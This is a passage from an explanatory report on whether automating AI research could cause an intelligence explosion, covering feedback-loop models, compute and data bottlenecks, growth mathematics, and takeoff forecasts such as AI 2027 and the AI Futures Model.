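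The simplest version has two loops. In the first, the current level of algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements easier or harder to find. This loop's strength is 1 − β in the Jones model. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more of the work of improving algorithms. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in research effort makes improvements arrive 0.8% faster, the second loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

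If the strengths add up to 1, A and its rate of increase rise by the same percentage, so growth stays steady. Above 1, progress accelerates by itself, and below 1 it slows unless people, chips or other outside inputs keep growing. Under full automation, the test gives the same answers as r. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the strengths are 1.40 and −0.01, which add up to 1.39. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, they are 0.7 and 0.

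The network can include more loops. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these help to make better AI. With several growing stocks the arithmetic is more complicated, but it still gives a sum to compare with 1, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add the condition that extra labour must be able to substitute for compute.

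Lower running costs form another loop, since a company can spend the savings on running more AI researchers. A METR test suggests that this loop is weak at present. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

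The strengths also change over time. If AI is good at improving only one part of training, the gains from that part soon run out. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress might then accelerate for a while and slow again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate at tasks with easily checked results, including improving algorithms, without a similar acceleration in the broader abilities most of the economy needs.

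### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of whether the main loop is already strong enough. It leaves out the slower loops through the economy and rearranges the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The returns to research effort, r.** They take this as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
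- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal multiple of training compute would. A 2.7-fold gain then adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Hardly any direct evidence exists for this, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

With r at 1, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency must lead to a 2.7-fold increase in research effort to keep the growth rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues measure these gains as natural logarithms, so a 2.7-fold increase counts as 1, and each of the 6.5 ECI points must add 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They describe this as a 15% gain, though as an ordinary compound gain it is closer to 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so in their model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to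 Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has recently risen by about 9% a point. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A gain of 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

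The 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely an overestimate. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. More importantly, the survey measured engineers' productivity, but the threshold applies to all research effort, including experimental compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or about 3% per point.

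An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight raised their productivity to four times the original level, the later points would each add about 15% on the scale used for the threshold. That is almost exactly what is required, even though the average is 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

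The threshold itself depends heavily on r. On the same logarithmic scale, it comes to:

| r | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.96 (Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's staff and compute) | 16% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill, from papers on language models) | 8% |

If r is 1.9, a 9% gain would be enough. But r could be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 22%.

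METR researchers who worked on the estimate call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. One indirect estimate of this effect combines the value of a more capable model with the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If one ECI point is worth 35% more AI researchers, the high end of the range given earlier, about half of research spending would have to go on running them to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, 16%, the whole research budget would barely be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research.

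## Could limited computing power or work that AI cannot do stop the acceleration?

Better AI multiplies research labour, but research also needs chips, data and time, and some of the work may need people. If labour grew a thousandfold while everything else stayed the same, progress might become hundreds of times faster or barely speed up, depending on how well the extra labour could replace whatever is scarce.

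Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of programming and 10 of waiting for a laboratory machine. AI that programs ten times as fast cuts the project to 19 days. At a hundred times it takes about 11 days, and with instant programming it still takes 10. Because nobody can speed up the last tenth of the work, the project can never become more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress:

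speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate, and S is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. For example, making 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65% faster.

Amdahl's law treats the ten days of waiting as fixed, but someone with almost unlimited programming labor might simulate the machine first and then need the real one for only two days. That would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 50 times.

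### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 2, the company uses 2% more compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

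In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort, F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour raises research effort as follows:

| σ | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Unlimited labour |
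|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ×4.3 | ×266 | no limit |
| 1 | ×3.2 | ×32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | ×1.8 | just under ×2 | ×2 |
| 0 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |

Whitfill and Wu then ask when progress would accelerate if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour must exceed 1, so a weight of one third requires r to be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find. They think it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

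### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from figures for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper over these years, and the companies used far more of it per employee.

When compute is measured in raw terms, companies appear to be replacing people with chips. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves. On this estimate, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration.

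But the companies' models were growing too. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest models, compute should be measured by how many such experiments a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not do without the experiments. This measure gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is about zero, extra labour would be almost useless without more experiments.

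The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Their initial size matters little. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but each test will still need ten times as much compute when the frontier grows tenfold. Raw compute is the right measure only if tests of a fixed size stay informative however large the frontier becomes.

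Whitfill and Wu got similar pairs of estimates when they used only DeepMind (2.30 and −0.01) or only the years from 2020 (1.49 and −0.77). But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 indicates complements.

The data are also thin, with fewer than 30 yearly observations, and the figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, which they needed to observe. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that puts the ratio at nine to one instead of one to three, with experiments taking 90% of research and development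 compute and final training runs only 10%. The two sources probably define research and training differently. Any constant ratio would give the same σ, but with figures this far apart nobody can be confident that the ratio was constant.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. AI agents could supply the labour, which would make the experiment cheaper. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

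### Getting more from each experiment

Chan and colleagues list several ways to get around a shortage of experimental compute. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help most. If AI researchers could learn from a model one tenth the size what they now learn from a larger one, the same chips would support many more experiments. Researchers can already use scaling laws to predict a larger model's loss from smaller ones, but small tests would have badly underrated the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Each improvement in extrapolation would also raise research effort only once, so if labour cannot otherwise replace experiments, extrapolation has to keep improving for research effort to keep growing.

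More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, provided they can keep testing at today's level of capability. If tests must instead keep up with the best model, which is the case where compute is the bottleneck, the algorithms don't help, because they make that model more powerful in equal proportion.

Skill at choosing experiments can also replace at least some compute. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to need less than half as much compute as the best human expert.

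Some improvements need little or no experimental compute. For example, AlphaEvolve found faster code for training Gemini, and a short timed run can show whether code is faster. The saving was small, though. Together, these replies make it unlikely that σ is zero, but they don't show that it is above 1.

### Tasks that only people can do

A company with plenty of chips could still need people for some of its research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones finds that how much AI speeds up any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli makes a similar division for AI research and adds the feedback loop. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can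 already do also counts as efficiency.

As AI takes over more tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest. Even so, research output has a ceiling, however much AI labour is available:

ceiling = output of people alone × (1 / human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well research tasks can replace one another, not how well labour can replace compute. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. If σ is 0, the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law:

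| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×6 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×370 |
| 99% | ×100 | ×134,000 |

If only efficiency improves, research eventually reaches this ceiling because the human-only tasks hold it back. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour never grows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and faster gains in one cannot make up for slow gains in the other.

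Tadepalli estimates a return for each, which must exceed 1, like r in the simpler model. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort yields slightly more than one doubling of AI labour.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and no longer ones, and uses METR's time horizon as that length. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of human times on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Better algorithms account for 46% of recent growth in the horizon, and counting only that part gives a return of 3.45.

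To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run would therefore narrow the uncertainty more than measuring anything else in the model.

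The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so its results do not account for the compute shortage that Whitfill and Wu studied. The capability estimate also looks too favourable, because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. For instance, people took only about ten minutes to judge each research proposal in TASTE, yet most models did no better than guessing. If research contains many short tasks like this, AI's growing ability to do longer tasks will not steadily shrink the share of work left to humans.

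Many of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics, also expected coming up with research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought that producing ideas would be easy but that telling good ones from bad would be the bottleneck.

Tadepalli's model could also be too pessimistic about acceleration. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any human would only be more efficient, but some forecasters expect that ability to drive an intelligence explosion.

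### Data

In five of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, participants named data as a possible limit. One said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Human-written text is running short, and Chan and colleagues add that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that already outperforms them.

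How serious a bottleneck data becomes depends partly on what algorithmic progress consists of. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and others that most of it lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge's opposite argument that most algorithmic progress consists of improvements in data. Some of these improvements, such as filtering poor text out of a training set, probably give only a one-time gain. But developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them.

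Models need less human data in fields where they can learn from quick automatic checks, such as coding, mathematics and parts of AI research. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an acceleration to those fields than to prevent it.

### Research that has to happen in order

Leading training runs can take three months or more. If a company needs three months to develop a new model and another three to train it, instant development would only double how often it produces one. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the delay from training. A company can keep improving one model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer could repeat a 90-day run in nine days. But it could also use the gain to train a better model for another 90 days, so it has to choose between producing models faster and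 improving each one more.

In the Jones model with λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes half an hour. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process.

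Trammell says that useful research effort is limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by "parallelisation technology", the means to divide up and recombine their work, whichever is scarcer. Examples of this technology include software that lets a team of AI agents share a project and a simulator accurate enough to test many factory designs at once. In AI research, some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips cannot shorten that wait. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do, and they would have to learn from one another's results.

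AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. But copies tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the outcome still depends on r. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

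Past data cannot distinguish these cases because the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, for a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra agents start to duplicate others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

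### Loops that add computing power

All of these estimates hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI can help to increase it. AI already helps engineers design chips, and robots could eventually do more of the work of making them. Companies can also spend the income from better AI on more data centres. Extra chips can run more AI researchers and also allow more experiments and larger training runs, so they relieve shortages that more labour alone might not.

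*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in a model of the whole economy. Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model's output reaches infinity within six years.

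Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

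The 13% depends on setting σ between tasks to 1, so that human-only work never becomes a bottleneck. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks could raise output by at most 43%. Davidson and colleagues themselves think bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but nobody has measured how quickly this would have to happen in practice. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to show dramatic growth.

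Part of the investment loop is already running, because AI companies can buy more chips as they grow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors fund much of this spending based on their expectations, so it can run ahead of revenue. It could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

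Feedback loops through hardware and the economy are also slower than the software loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that they may take five to twenty years, compared with a few months for algorithms. If a software-driven acceleration ran short of compute within its first year, most of the extra chips would have to come from factories already built or under construction when the acceleration began.

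## How fast could a takeoff be, and where would it slow down?

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research disagree about whether superintelligence would follow within months or only after many years. Part of the disagreement is mathematical. In the Jones model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the first nine doublings of efficiency take 17 months. The infinitely many doublings after that take less than another two months in total, so the model reaches infinite efficiency about 19 months after it starts. Hardly anyone expects a real system to reach infinite efficiency, so something must slow the growth first. Ord examines what that could be and how explosive the growth could get before it slows.

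### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and super-exponential growth has a rising one. Singular growth would reach infinity at a finite date. The usual models of AI research make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of current capability:

dA/dt = k × A^s

Ord calls this exponent r, but it differs from the returns to research effort, λ/β, so calling it s avoids confusion. In the Jones model with full automation, s equals 1 + λ − β, so s is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. If s is 0.5, capability grows with the square of time. If s is 1, growth is exponential. If s is above 1, even at 1.001, growth is singular, so all super-exponential growth in these models is also singular.

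That result comes from the choice of formula. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After ten years it would be growing by 1,200% a month and would be astronomically high but still finite. Ord also describes how such growth could arise. If AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, progress is proportional to A × log A. Capability then grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

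### Why generation time matters

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. Ord therefore focuses on generation time, which is how long each round takes.

Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and each model helps to build the next. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The time per doubling falls from six months to three, then to six weeks and three weeks, so growth is super-exponential. But each model adds only a finite gain, so capability stays finite at every date as long as each model takes six months to build.

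Singular growth needs infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the first ten rounds take 35 months and the first thousand take 90, but the total keeps growing without limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, starting at 12 months, all of them fit into 24 months.

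The size of the gains matters much less than how fast generation time shrinks. Ord proves that if generation time shrinks fast enough, growth is singular (it reaches infinity in finite time) as long as the gains add up without limit. Adding the same small amount in every generation is enough.

### Solomonoff's example

Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years. Once AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in total, and all the rest fit into the following three months.

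Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips:

| Months from the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed if a doubling takes at least 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ×2 | ×2 |
| 36 | ×4 | ×4 |
| 42 | ×8 | ×8 |
| 45 | ×16 | ×16 |
| 48 | infinite | ×32 |
| 60 | | ×512 |

With the three-month minimum, growth is exponential from month 45, but computers then become 16 times as fast every year, compared with 1.4 times before automation. Growth can therefore be very fast even if it isn't singular. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

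Solomonoff's example also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which has not been true of Moore's law.

### Where growth would slow down

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Gains from the fastest kinds of improvement soon run out unless the slower kinds also make progress.

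If each round improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then super-exponential as AI takes over and shortens each round. When the rounds can get no shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It finally levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

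That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits that only a different technology could overcome. Training data may lack knowledge from some fields, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. An explosion could also stop early because of a weakness in the system that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability.

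Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. As a system's success rate on a kind of task approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. Ord warns that time horizons behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

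### What early measurements can't show

The two versions of Solomonoff's example are identical for the first 45 months, even though one reaches infinity three months later. Someone measuring only computer speed during those 45 months could not tell which version they were in.

Ord concludes that whether growth is singular depends on the whole future path of returns and generation times, so measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of the path. High returns over some range are still limited evidence for an explosion, and low returns are limited evidence against one. Ord suggests watching how returns change and how far generation times could fall. Regulators could ask leading companies to report how long their rounds of pretraining and reinforcement learning take.

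For most practical purposes, however, the amount of progress that would occur within a year or two matters more than whether growth is singular. Several groups have built simulations to estimate that amount.

### Davidson's two models

Davidson's 2023 model estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do all cognitive work, using the human brain as a guide, and how much less it would need to do the first 20% of it. The larger the gap between the two, the slower the takeoff. With Davidson's preferred inputs, AI matches humans at all cognitive work in about 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than the model assumed, and using newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

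A later model by Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts on the day AI fully automates AI research. It keeps compute fixed and simulates how software improves from then on, using ranges for three main inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
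- **The returns to research effort.** These range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after an adjustment for the limited supply of compute.
- **The distance to the ceiling.** Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion (10^16) times as efficient. The returns fall steadily as it improves and reach zero at the ceiling.

The model gives about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. Progress averaging 30 times today's pace over a year would require a radically new approach to AI.

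The initial speed-up matters more than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress without extra compute requires six years' worth of software progress. A sixfold initial speed-up that lasted a year would be enough, even without further acceleration, and their range gives a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities are close to the model's final results, which suggests that later acceleration and slowdown roughly cancel out across the simulations.

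The feedback is also weak in the typical simulation. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. If that extra labour speeds up progress only eightfold, each doubling of labour speeds it up by about 24%. With returns of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 97% as long as the one before.

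The size of the initial speed-up is therefore crucial, but the evidence for it is thin. In one survey, five researchers estimated that this amount of AI labour would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the combined figure was 14. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1, so a fixed supply of compute never caps research effort.

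### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The calculations behind its takeoff are by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, while being faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. They then estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone with no extra training compute, and how much AI would speed them up:

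| Next milestone | Time needed by humans alone | Speed-up from AI during this step | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equal to the best human AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| AI vastly better at AI research | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
| AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 2 months |

These estimates are medians. The median for all three steps together is about a year, but the 80% interval for reaching superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this median.

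The speed-up of 25 in the forecast depends heavily on judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland began with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have the same total compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which gave a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. The 2.5 drew on answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. After a deduction for the AIs' lack of diversity, the result was 26.

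A second survey-based method gave 24. A third, which multiplied separate sources of speed-up, gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this estimate less weight because it felt too high.

### How the forecast changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. It puts more emphasis on research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. In this model, progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's inputs, this happened in 38% of simulations.

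The new model moved the group's median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence followed within three years of automated coding in 43% of simulations. Lifland's own estimate was higher, at 60%, partly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

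The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model had extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough to automate a company's coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to forecast automated coding, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers, and its forecasts were slightly earlier.

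The largest change in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

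They used several methods to forecast when AI would surpass human AI researchers:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's benefit to research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
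| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several use data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. The earliest date is the least secure. Keeping only the simulations that match the new evidence assumes the model's structure was right and only its inputs were wrong, but an observation with a probability below 4% could also mean that the structure was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

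Most of these revisions concern when AI will automate research, not how fast it will improve afterwards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) includes a simple extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord says a short run of data can't establish whether the acceleration will compound.

### Measurements and guesses

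The AI 2027 forecast gives an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years for how long people alone would need to complete the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation combined this guess with others to produce a median date of April 2028, which looks far more precise than its inputs.

| Forecast | Inputs based on data | Inputs based mainly on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Past growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed to automate all cognitive work, and the gap between 20% and 100% automation |
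| Davidson and Houlden | Past growth in software efficiency and research effort | Initial speed-up and distance to the ceiling |
| AI 2027 | A few small surveys | Time people would need for each step, and most of the speed-ups |
| AI Futures Model, November 2026 | METR's estimate of the current acceleration, and staff reports of productivity | Future improvement in research taste, and how far skill at AI research carries over to other work |

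Even the data-based inputs often need judgment. For example, METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI is partly a guess.

The forecasters largely accept the criticism. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Forethought similarly warns that its results depend heavily on guesswork. Both groups argue that models are still useful, and the AI Futures Project says they make its reasoning explicit. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it on the models' websites and see how the results change. The models are therefore worth building, mostly for finding out which assumptions matter, but this isn't a reason to trust their exact dates.

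### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, shows how much one assumption can change a forecast. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two parts of research taste. The first is the ability to tell whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale. Developers can check this fairly easily, so AI can learn it from feedback. The second is the ability to tell whether a better score means a more useful system. If both improve at the same rate, AI in the model surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second improves a sixth as fast, that happens in February 2029.

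The slower rate is itself a guess, but the models' poor results on TASTE make it plausible.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that surpasses experts in other fields. The AI Futures Model treats this step as another milestone in AI research. People who expect a slower takeoff often argue that AI companies will first have to collect data from those other fields. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so Tadepalli argues that it should not persuade anyone who expects a later bottleneck. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it in detail.

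The delay could be long if AI has to learn from its use in hospitals, factories or courts, because those organisations would have to adopt it first. But very capable AI researchers might find ways for AI to learn from much less data, though nobody has yet observed a superhuman AI researcher trying.

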